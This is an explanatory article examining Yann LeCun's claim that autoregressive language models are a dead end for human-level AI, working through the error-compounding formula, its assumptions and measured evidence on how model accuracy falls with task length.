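# The argument that autoregressive language models are a dead end for human-level AI

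## The claim, its premises and how a language model produces text

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, with each piece depending on the pieces before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. Much of the AI industry expects larger and better-trained versions to reach human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across the range of what they can do and learn, including physical tasks. Some researchers disagree because they think the models are limited by how they generate text and by the material they learn from, and that no amount of scaling (larger networks, more data, more computing power) will bring them to human level.

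The best-known advocate of this view is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026), he built the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s, which phone cameras and driver-assistance systems still use. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 to launch its AI research laboratory, and left in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which pursues a different design. He therefore has a commercial stake in the claim, though he was making it years before the company existed.

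### From tokens to text

Before a model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, usually words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. An autoregressive model assigns a probability to a whole sequence of tokens, x₁ to xₙ, by multiplying one probability per token:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". If each word in "The glass fell and broke." is one token, and so is the full stop, then the probability of the sentence is the chance of "The" at the start of a text, times the chance of "glass" after "The", times the chance of "fell" after "The glass", and so on to the full stop. The equation is an identity of probability theory that holds for any distribution over sequences, so writing the probability as a product does not restrict which distributions can be expressed. If language models have a built-in limit, it must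 come from how the network computes the factors, from the data it learned them from, or from how a program uses them to generate text.

To generate text, a program runs the network on the tokens so far, up to a maximum length called the context window. One run from input to output is a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In an invented example, a model given "The glass fell and" assigns 0.55 to "broke", 0.30 to "shattered", 0.05 to "rolled" and the remaining 0.10 to all other tokens. The program then either samples, drawing one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, or takes the most likely token. If it draws "broke", it appends the word and runs the network again on the longer text. If the full stop now gets 0.70, the probability of generating "broke." is 0.55 × 0.70, or about 0.39. The basic loop has no step that goes back and replaces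 a token, so if the program had drawn "rolled", the network would have continued from there, perhaps with "away".

*Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a reply to LeCun's slides, works through a similar example and stresses that no hidden state of mind persists between passes, since the next probabilities depend only on the preceding tokens. This is mathematically correct but can mislead about how the computation works. In the usual networks, the computation for a new token uses intermediate results from earlier positions, which programs keep in a cache to save time.

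The network acquires its probabilities in pretraining. Engineers feed it trillions of tokens of existing text, have it predict each next token, and adjust its weights to lower a penalty. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that followed. With the numbers above, it is about 0.6 if the text continues with "broke" and about 3.0 if it continues with "rolled". Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the next token. LeCun has championed this method, called self-supervised learning, for many years. In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he called language models an impressive demonstration that it works. He objects to what the models predict and how they generate text.

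Pretraining produces a system that continues documents. Developers then fine-tune it on sample answers so that it responds to questions, and since 2024 they have also used large-scale reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models. In this stage, the model makes many attempts at a problem, such as one in mathematics, and writes a long chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in tokens, before each answer. A separate procedure, called a verifier, checks the answers, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. A reasoning model is still autoregressive because it generates one token at a time, each based on all the tokens before it. But part of its training rewards complete solutions, so "it only predicts the next word" doesn't fully describe how it was trained.

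### The argument in seven premises

LeCun has made his case mostly in talks and interviews, and its parts seldom appear all together. Assembled, they run as follows.

1. Errors compound. Every token carries some chance of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers, so the chance of a wholly correct answer shrinks as the answer grows longer.
2. Computation per token is fixed. The network does roughly the same amount of work for each token, however hard the question.
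3. Planning is weak. The model commits to one token after another, without searching among complete answers or predicting what its actions would bring about.
4. Lasting memory is missing. What a model processes in use leaves its weights unchanged.
5. Text is narrow. It carries far less information about the world than the senses deliver.
6. A grounded world model is missing. From text alone, a system does not acquire an internal model that predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action.
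7. Human-level AI needs what the premises above deny to language models, and neither scaling, nor further training, nor added components will supply it.

Conclusion: autoregressive language models cannot reach human-level AI, however far developers scale them.

Most of this was already in the Fridman interview. LeCun named four abilities that language models lack or have only in a very primitive form: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He also made the point about errors and compared the text a model trains on with what a child takes in through the eyes. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said that intelligence needs to be grounded in some reality, but that a simulated one would be enough and a body isn't required.

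The premises are largely independent, so evidence against one does not refute the others. If errors, fixed computation and weak planning are real defects of token-by-token generation, they would also affect a model that learned from video but also generated its output token by token. The narrowness of text and the lack of grounding would affect any text-trained system, even one that composed its answers by another method. The memory premise concerns freezing the weights after training.

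The argument depends heavily on the seventh premise. Someone may accept that a language model alone has no lasting memory but think that attaching a database solves the problem well enough, in which case the conclusion does not follow.

### From the 2022 position paper to October 2026

The programme behind the argument dates from June 2022, when LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed an architecture for machines that could reason, plan, learn as efficiently as humans and animals, and represent the world at several levels of abstraction. He told ZDNET, in *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, that the paper was like an account of the basic principles of rockets that leaves out how to build one. He was fairly mild about existing methods that year. In *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes him as calling current deep learning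 "necessary but not sufficient" and possibly "a component" of a future intelligent system.

LeCun's tone hardened after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. On 24 March 2023 he argued the affirmative in a debate announced by New York University's Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, and said that the errors of autoregressive models diverge exponentially. In slides from that July, LeCun (2023) called such models "doomed", arguing that nobody can make them factual, non-toxic or controllable. He repeated the claim as the models changed. LeCun (2024) showed the same slide in a lecture that January, and PPC Land reported the claim from a seminar on 10 September 2025.

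In 2026 LeCun put more emphasis on the physical world. At Brown on 1 April he said that an industry with hundreds of billions invested was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September he said that language models were not a viable path to systems with human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). In Seoul on 12 October he said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), which relayed a report from The Korea Herald.

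"Dead end" is often a paraphrase of LeCun. The reporter chose the words in the Brown account, and Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026) gives them only in indirect speech, from a Financial Times interview. LeCun does not think human-level AI is impossible. He told the Brown audience that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to it.

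### Three conclusions under one label

"Dead end" can stand for at least three claims, and they need very different amounts of support.

The most modest version of the claim is that scaling text-trained models will not be enough to reach human-level AI. LeCun has held this view consistently. In a post on 23 October 2023, he wrote that bigger models and more data would not fix the models' limited reasoning and planning (LeCun, 2023). In May 2025 he said that human-level AI would not come "by just scaling up LLMs", as quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. Someone can accept this version and still expect a language model with memory, tools and cameras attached to reach that level.

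A stronger claim is that a language model cannot be the core of a human-level system, whatever developers attach to it. LeCun makes this claim too, most plainly in *AI for the Real World*, speaking to Annelies Gamble, whose firm has invested in his company. Asked whether today's models will lead to human-level intelligence or something similar, he answered "Absolutely no". He told her that language would serve "as an interface to a system that thinks". He also dismissed chain of thought as a very inefficient way of making such models approximate reasoning, so he evidently means to include reasoning models. The Sciences Po statement also fits this stronger claim. On this view, a language model may still be one part of a human-level system, much as he had allowed in 2022.

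The most radical claim is that researchers should drop the whole approach. LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that anyone really interested in human-level AI should "abandon the idea of generative AI", and Language Log records his advice to researchers not to work on language models. This advice is about research aimed at human-level AI. In the same interview he called the models useful and said that people could build a whole ecosystem of applications around them. In May 2023, however, he predicted that ChatGPT and similar systems would fade into obscurity within five years and be replaced by other architectures, according to an attendee's notes, *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023). The prediction has until May 2028 to come true, but it looks unlikely to, since LeCun himself was complaining in June 2026 of a "monoculture" built on language models.

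He has not always kept to the stronger claim. Observer reported that at the VivaTech conference on 17 June 2026 he allowed that building better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way". If he meant this literally, it contradicts what he told Gamble. But the concession itself is the reporter's paraphrase, and by September he was again denying that the path was viable. It seems safest to treat the claim about the core as his settled position, and the call to drop the approach as his advice on where researchers should put their effort.

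### Code, mathematics and the physical world

LeCun exempts code and mathematics from his objection. He told Gamble that language models do well at both because reasoning in these fields means manipulating symbols. In Seoul he similarly described both as tasks with predictable sequences. The exemption has widened since July 2023, when his slides listed help with writing code among the strengths of language models but put "reasoning, planning, math" among their weaknesses.

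Moving mathematics from one list to the other may just be a fair response to better models, but it is hard to reconcile with the premise about errors. A proof or a program is a long string of tokens that one wrong step can ruin, so if errors compounded regardless of subject, models should be among their worst at mathematics and code. Either errors do not accumulate in that way, or something about these fields, perhaps the ease of checking results, keeps them down. LeCun has nonetheless kept the premise. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, repeats that the errors of autoregressive models diverge exponentially with length.

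LeCun argues that the objection applies fully to data that are continuous, noisy and high-dimensional. Predicting a token is manageable because the options are finite and the network can give each one a number. A video frame of a thousand by a thousand pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each value, has 256³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number more than seven million digits long. LeCun told Fridman that nobody knows how to represent distributions over such spaces usefully. In his example, a camera pans across a room, and the earlier frames do not determine the texture of the carpet about to come into view. According to The Next Web, he argues that a system that must predict every pixel anyway produces a blurry average. He proposes predicting an abstract representation that leaves out such details.

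A video cut into tokens goes through the same product formula as a sentence, so the contrast between finite text and continuous video is less sharp than it sounds. In his March 2024 lecture slides, LeCun himself listed image patches and speech segments among the things a token can represent (LeCun, 2024). The objection then depends on the empirical question of whether a model that devotes much of its capacity to unpredictable detail also learns the underlying structure.

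As evidence that something is missing, LeCun said in Seoul that there are still no fully self-driving cars or robots that can do a task without training for it. Any teenager, by contrast, learns to drive with a few hours of practice.

### Why LeCun rejects the term "AGI"

Most of the industry calls its goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI. LeCun said "I hate that term" in a talk that Columbia Engineering reported, because he considers human intelligence highly specialized. Goldfeder and colleagues develop this point with the example of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is superb by human standards but weak compared with an ordinary chess program. They argue that evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive what is outside that range.

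Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a human brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since one describes what a brain could learn in principle and the other what it can do within those limits.

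As a substitute, the paper proposes "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", the ability to adapt so as to exceed people at any task they can do, and to adapt to useful tasks beyond the human range. It is measured by how quickly a system learns something new, which affects what counts as evidence about language models. A model that passes the bar exam after training on trillions of tokens scores poorly, while LeCun's stock example of a ten-year-old who learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in one go scores very well. The paper also rejects the idea of any single architecture as the "one paradigm to rule them all", and it favours world models but does not require them.

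## The calculation that errors compound with every token

The premise about errors is the only one of the seven that LeCun has put as a formula. Picture all possible answers to a question as a tree, in which every branching point has one branch for each token in the vocabulary and every path outwards from the root is a text. Only a small part of the tree consists of correct answers. Let e be the probability that any one generated token takes the text out of that part. The text is still correct after one token with probability 1 − e, after two with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and after n tokens with probability

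P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. The half-life is the length at which the chance of success falls to one half. Solving (1 − e)ⁿ = ½ gives n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − e), which is about ln 2 / e, or 0.69 / e, when e is small. The half-life is therefore 69 tokens at an error rate of 1% and 693 tokens at 0.1%. A model needs an e of about 0.0014%, or one fatal token in 72,000, to have an even chance of producing 50,000 correct tokens, the length of a short novel.

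Halving the error rate, e, only doubles the half-life, which is why LeCun thinks better training can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. In a thread of posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he wrote that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, may also reduce e without changing the exponential decay. He thought a real solution would have to make language models non-autoregressive while preserving their fluency.

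But the formula puts no lower limit on e. For any given length, success is likely if e is low enough, so "doomed" requires the further claim that e cannot fall far enough for the lengths that human-level work demands. On the slide in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun asserts that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)" but gives no estimate of e.

Sources disagree about where the formula first appeared. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) names LeCun (2022) as the formula's most-cited statement but quotes no passage. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a LinkedIn post from May 2023. LeCun's earlier thread links to the slides from his opening statement at the New York University debate of 24 March 2023. March 2023 is therefore the earliest date the evidence supports, and the attribution to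 the 2022 paper looks like a mistake.

### What the formula assumes

Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula:

- Constant rate: e is the same at every position in the text.
- Independence: an error at one position does not make an error at another more or less likely.
- No recovery: a text that has gone wrong stays wrong.

LeCun's 2024 slide mentions none of them. By September 2025 he had added the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land.

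Suppose e is a hazard rate, meaning the chance of going wrong at a given token if the text has not gone wrong before. The probability of getting through n tokens without an error is then the product of n factors of the form 1 − e, whether or not errors are independent. Independence matters when someone estimates e by counting mistakes. Suppose one token in 1,000 commits the text to a falsehood, and nine more wrong tokens follow from it. Counting all ten gives an error rate of 1%, and the formula then gives a 37% chance of getting through 100 tokens without an error. The true chance is about 90%, because e should include only the first error in each run.

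Arbuzov and colleagues argue that errors do cluster like this. Most slips, they say, such as an odd synonym or a grammatical error, have no consequences, but a wrong choice at a critical point produces a fluent continuation consistent with the mistake. If they are right, errors are not independent, but their account partly supports the assumption that the model never recovers from an error, since a continuation that stays consistent with a mistake does not correct it.

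Whether a model can recover from an error depends partly on what it means to leave the tree. On a strict reading, a text leaves the tree only when no continuation could make it acceptable. Recovery is then impossible by definition, but e counts only irreparable tokens. A chain of thought may contain hardly any of these before the final answer, because the model can always write that the last step was wrong. On a looser reading, e is the rate of ordinary mistakes. A rate of about 1% is then plausible, but the definition allows later tokens to correct them. The argument is persuasive when it combines the size of e from the looser reading with the permanence of errors from the strict one, but this is inconsistent because the two readings define e differently.

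### Exposure bias

The worry that errors compound is older than LeCun's formula. A network trained to continue text written by people has to continue its own text when it generates, and that text may contain kinds of mistakes absent from the training data. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A commenter quoted in *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* gives an example from chess commentary, in which ChatGPT writes that a queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books do not make that mistake, so the model must continue a text unlike any it was trained on, and its next moves make less and less sense.

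Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, put this into mathematics by treating language modelling as imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. Let ε be the model's average error per token when the preceding text is genuine, and T the length of the output. If the model's own mistakes did no further harm, the total error over the output would be Tε. In the worst case each mistake spoils the predictions after it, the error per token grows in proportion to the position, and the total reaches T²ε. The real total lies between the two:

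Tε ≤ total error ≤ T²ε

To find out where, they used the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which has 117 million parameters. They gave it the first 50 tokens of about 20,000 Wikipedia passages and had it continue each one to at most 512 tokens. A copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text served as the expert. The accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length. This counts against the assumption of a constant error rate, but in LeCun's favour, because if the chance of a fatal error also rises along the text, the chance of success falls even faster than (1 − e)ⁿ.

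However, the effect was much smaller than "quadratic" suggests. The total was roughly 1.4 to 1.7 times the minimum Tε, depending on how the program chose tokens, while the worst case at 512 tokens would have been 512 times the minimum. Arora and colleagues also measured distance from a stand-in expert rather than correctness, and they used a small model trained only by imitation.

The standard remedy for compounding errors in imitation learning is to let the learner act, see where it goes wrong and train it to recover. One defender of LeCun's argument, quoted in *Contra LeCun*, accordingly blamed the problem on pure imitation rather than autoregression. He doubted that anyone could collect enough examples of model mistakes with their corrections, and thought the collection would have to be many times bigger than the internet. Reinforcement learning avoids some of this difficulty because the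 model trains on its own attempts, including its mistakes, and nobody has to write the corrections by hand.

A commenter on the same post gave a derivation that doesn't depend on correctness. Let p be the process that generates human text and q the model. A typical human text of n tokens has a probability under p of about exp(−nH(p)), where H(p), the entropy, is the average surprise per token. A typical text from the model has a probability under p of about exp(−n(D + H(q))), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q departs from p. The ratio of the second probability to the first shrinks like exp(−nτ), with τ = D + H(q) − H(p), so the output resembles the training data less as it gets longer.

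*Contra LeCun* answered that ratios of this kind shrink exponentially for almost any two distributions over many variables, and that a text can make sense even if a human would be very unlikely to write it. This seems right. One novelist would be extremely unlikely to write another's books, but that doesn't make either novelist's work bad. The derivation also has a gap. The commenter assumed that τ is positive, but D + H(q) is the average surprise of the model's text under p, and a program that always picks very likely tokens can produce text that is less surprising than what people write.

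### When a text can recover

The bluntest reply to LeCun in that discussion was that "inner monologue works", a remark Arbuzov and colleagues attribute to the writer Gwern. A model that reasons in writing can put down a wrong answer, revise it and arrive at a right one, so the probability of error does not always increase with the length of the output.

A model with two states shows how much difference this makes. At each token, a text that is on track goes off track with probability e, and a text that is off track gets back with probability r. If sₙ is the probability of being on track after n tokens, then

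sₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)sₙ + r(1 − sₙ)

Setting sₙ₊₁ equal to sₙ gives the level at which the process settles, r/(e + r). For a text that starts on track, the full solution is

sₙ = r/(e + r) + (e/(e + r)) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

With r = 0 this reduces to LeCun's formula. With e = 1% and r = 10%, the probability is 94% after 10 tokens and levels off at 91% by about 50. With the same e, it levels off at 50% if r = 1% and at 9% if r = 0.1%. The exponential term remains, but it now describes how quickly the probability levels off.

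The 91% is the chance of being on track at a given moment. The chance of never having slipped is still (1 − e)ⁿ, so the two-state model helps only where the final state matters and the history does not, as with scratch work before an answer, a program that the model can edit until it runs, or a draft that a later version replaces. It does not help with copying a long number digit by digit, with a finished proof, in which every line must be correct, or with irreversible actions, such as making a payment or deleting the only copy of a file.

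To recover from a mistake, the model also needs some way to detect it. It may catch an arithmetic error by checking the sum, but if it has learned a wrong date, rereading will not reveal the error, and its recovery rate for that error is close to zero. There is some evidence that the network often contains the information needed for a correction. Arbuzov and colleagues cite work by Gao and others, who could read the correct answer from a network's intermediate layers in more than 80% of the cases where its output was wrong. However, the presence of the correct answer in those layers does not ensure that the model will output it.

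Miranda proposes fitting both models to data from systems that work with a hard checker such as Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. If a chain with a recovery rate above zero matches the success of these systems at different lengths better than (1 − e)ⁿ does, the formula's algebra is correct but does not describe them. His post does not report results from this test.

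*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, a blog post, applies the argument to LeCun's own proposal. Unless a world model is perfect, its errors will also build up along an imagined sequence of states. LeCun's slides show the same world model applied at successive time steps. He equates the scheme with model predictive control, an engineering method in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan, observes the result and plans again. The new observation keeps the errors in check. But a language model that runs a program and reads the output also receives a new observation, so this is no reason to prefer either design.

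### The key-token model

Arbuzov and colleagues challenge the assumption of a constant rate from the opposite direction to Arora and colleagues. They divide tokens into a small number of key tokens, such as factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic, and a large remainder that grammar and the preceding text all but determine. With k key tokens among n, and a separate error rate for each group, the formula becomes

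P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They assume that e_non falls towards zero as context accumulates, so the result depends almost entirely on how k grows with n. To estimate k, they rely on Fang and others, who compared how well a model predicts each token with a long context and with a short one. The long context made a substantial difference for about 9% of tokens in natural text.

If k is 9% of n at every length, though, the decay is still exponential, with a half-life about eleven times longer (some 770 tokens instead of 69 when e_key is 1%). The decay is slower than exponential only if k grows more slowly than the text. The table gives the chance of success for several rates of growth in k, with e_key at 1% and e_non at zero, which is a generous assumption. The figures are illustrations calculated from the formula, not measurements.

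| Number of key tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token (LeCun's formula) | 0.004% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 9% of the text | 40% | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| Square root of n | 73% | 37% | 4% |
| 10 × log₁₀ n | 74% | 67% | 61% |
| 9% of the text, up to a maximum of 100 | 40% | 37% | 37% |

Arbuzov and colleagues offer the slower growth as a hypothesis. They reason that even a book-length argument works within a finite frame of knowledge and needs a limited number of critical decisions. That is plausible for a book with one thesis but much less so for a large program, in which every new function requires new decisions. Their evidence doesn't support the hypothesis either. One prediction they list for their framework is that the ratio of k to n is "small and stable", but if the ratio is stable, the decay remains exponential.

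Arbuzov and colleagues also rely on a method by Pang and others that discards 99% of the stored context and loses less than 1.5% in accuracy, which they take to mean that k has an upper limit. But that result concerns how much of the preceding text a model needs to keep, and a model could need very little of it and still risk a fatal error in every new paragraph. The measurement by Fang and others has a similar limitation, since a mistake on a token that depends on distant context is not necessarily fatal. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge much of this, calling the framework "a synthesis, not a derivation" and noting that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

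Even if e_non tends to zero, the remaining tokens' contribution to success can keep declining as the text gets longer. If e_non falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the position in the text, that contribution declines as a power of the length. It levels off only if e_non falls faster than 1/t.

### A bound that does without independence

The most careful recent case on LeCun's side is Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. Majumdar defines sequence fidelity, F, as the probability that an output of L tokens ends up within a set tolerance of a reference answer. He assumes that as long as the output is acceptable, each new token has a chance of at least ε of exceeding the tolerance by itself. From this and some conditions on how errors combine he derives

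F ≤ γ(L) × e^(−εL)

The factor γ(L) is at most 1 and gets smaller as earlier deviations make later ones more likely. The result improves on (1 − e)ⁿ because it allows errors to depend on one another in complicated ways and the error rate to vary. As long as that rate never drops below ε, the probability of success still falls at least exponentially.

However, Majumdar's conditions include the assumption that a model cannot recover from an error. He requires a measure of distance between output and reference that never shrinks as the two texts grow, and he explains that this keeps later tokens from undoing an earlier error. For code, he suggests counting failed tests, but this measure does not meet his requirement. If a program defines a function incorrectly near the top and then redefines it correctly further down, the number of failed tests drops.

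Majumdar does soften it for ordinary language, where the distance can ignore differences of wording. An output then starts to drift only once its meaning is so wrong that no continuation could bring it back to the reference answer. This is the strict reading of LeCun's tree again, and it raises the same difficulty, because ε becomes the rate of irreparable errors and the proof assumes that this rate stays above zero at every step. Majumdar justifies the assumption by the ambiguity of the task, which makes sense for a short story, since readers want different things from it. But he classifies formal proofs and fully specified programs as unambiguous, so for these tasks a nonzero rate would have to come from defects in the model, and he gives no reason why those should persist.

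Majumdar also argues that code tolerates errors better than poetry does. Most tokens in code depend on their neighbours, so a deviation does only local damage, whereas a word in a poem may depend on any other through rhyme, imagery or tone. The intuition is good, but his theorem gives it little support. For code he proves only that γ(L) falls no faster than some exponential, which is true of every task. His account of checking is more useful. A verifier that inspects the text so far and repairs deviations slows the decay. Such a verifier suits code because it can test syntax and types immediately, whereas the quality of a poem depends partly on lines the model has yet to write.

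## How success falls with task length in measured systems

To measure whether errors compound, an experimenter needs a long task with equally hard steps and a way to see which step failed first. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses such a task, built from simple arithmetic. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common English words. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and 57.

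The task provides all the knowledge needed in the dictionary and the plan in the sequence of words, so a model can fail only in carrying out the steps. Sinha and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per step would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. The models made almost no errors when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers, so the difficulty lay in doing both while keeping a total up to date.

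### Why small gains in accuracy lengthen tasks

Let p be the probability of getting one step right, and H the number of steps a model can complete without a mistake with probability s. Under the assumptions behind LeCun's formula, pᴴ = s, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

H = ln s / ln p

For s = ½ this is the half-life again. A model that gets 80% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 3 steps. This rises to about 7 steps at 90%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Improving from 80% to 90% therefore adds fewer than four steps, while improving from 99% to 99.9% adds more than 600.

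LeCun holds the error rate fixed and lets the text grow, whereas Sinha and colleagues calculate how much longer a task can be at a fixed success rate as accuracy improves. Under their formula, a rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task a model can complete, though the same rise looks like stagnation on a benchmark of short questions. The formula does not show whether accuracy will keep rising. In the running-sum experiment, however, larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, even where both were nearly perfect on the first step.

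### Errors in the model's own record

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, so the assumption of a constant rate failed for these models. To separate the effect of a longer context from the effect of the mistakes in it, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial histories containing a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with a flawless history, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning.

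Self-conditioning resembles exposure bias, but at the level of whole answers. A network trained to produce likely continuations is more likely to give a wrong total when its record is full of wrong totals. The effect persisted in models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a flawless history but got worse when the history contained errors.

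Reasoning removed the effect of earlier mistakes on later accuracy. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning rewards completing the task over continuing the text plausibly, and because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh. The chains of thought they inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. This suggests that the models avoided the effect of old mistakes by ignoring them, which is a weaker ability than finding and correcting them.

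Other remedies worked less well. When told to recheck the total at every turn, Gemma3 models improved at first and then ran out of context, while the Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check. Deleting old turns from the context helped, but this suits only tasks where the latest state contains everything the model needs. Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures from three more realistic tests of AI agents, models that take actions in a software environment. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, but warn that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

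In a further experiment, they gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model they tried managed more than six words, including DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters. With reasoning, which gives the network more computation, DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

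Under the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one fatal error in nearly 10,000 steps. The model presumably writes several tokens per step, so the error rate per token must be even lower. GPT-5 is autoregressive, so e can be far below 1% in the kind of system LeCun calls doomed, at least on a task this simple.

### Accuracy that falls off a cliff

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, obtained a result that looks worse for the models than LeCun's formula. They gave GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two versions of Gemini 2.5 repetitive tasks of adjustable length N, though not every model did every task. The tasks were replacing each letter in a string with the next letter of a short alphabet, adding two N-digit numbers, and multiplying strings of Pauli operators, which are small matrices from quantum mechanics with a simple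 multiplication table. The models could not use tools, and an answer counted only if every symbol was right.

With independent errors at a constant rate, the negative logarithm of the success rate would grow in proportion to N. It grew faster on all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then collapsed around a characteristic length, which ranged from 7 to 344 steps. Hou and colleagues describe this with the formula

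P(correct) = exp(−β₀ N αᴺ⁻¹)

where β₀ is the initial error rate per step and α the factor by which each additional unit of length raises it. The fitted values of α lay between 1.003 and 1.10. In an invented example with β₀ at 0.1% and α at 1.05, success is 98% at 10 steps, 58% at 50 and practically zero at 100, whereas a constant error rate of 0.1% would leave 90% at 100. Other curves with a similar bend fit the data about equally well, so this particular equation deserves little weight. The departure from a simple exponential is clear.

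Hou and colleagues infer that earlier errors make later errors more likely, but they do not identify the mechanism. They scored only whether the whole answer was right, so their results cannot show whether errors build up along the output or a longer string makes every step harder, including the first. Accuracy drops sharply at lengths far below the limit of the context window, so lack of space is not the main cause. Each prompt contained ten problems, so the models produced about ten times as much output as one problem of length N requires. A short program can do any of these tasks at any length, so the drop limits a model that must work unaided much more than one that can run code.

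### METR's time horizons

Most work does not divide into equal steps, so the research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, a method introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals to attempt a collection of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works on them. An agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

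METR's estimates of the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), according to Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months. The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth may have accelerated from 2024.

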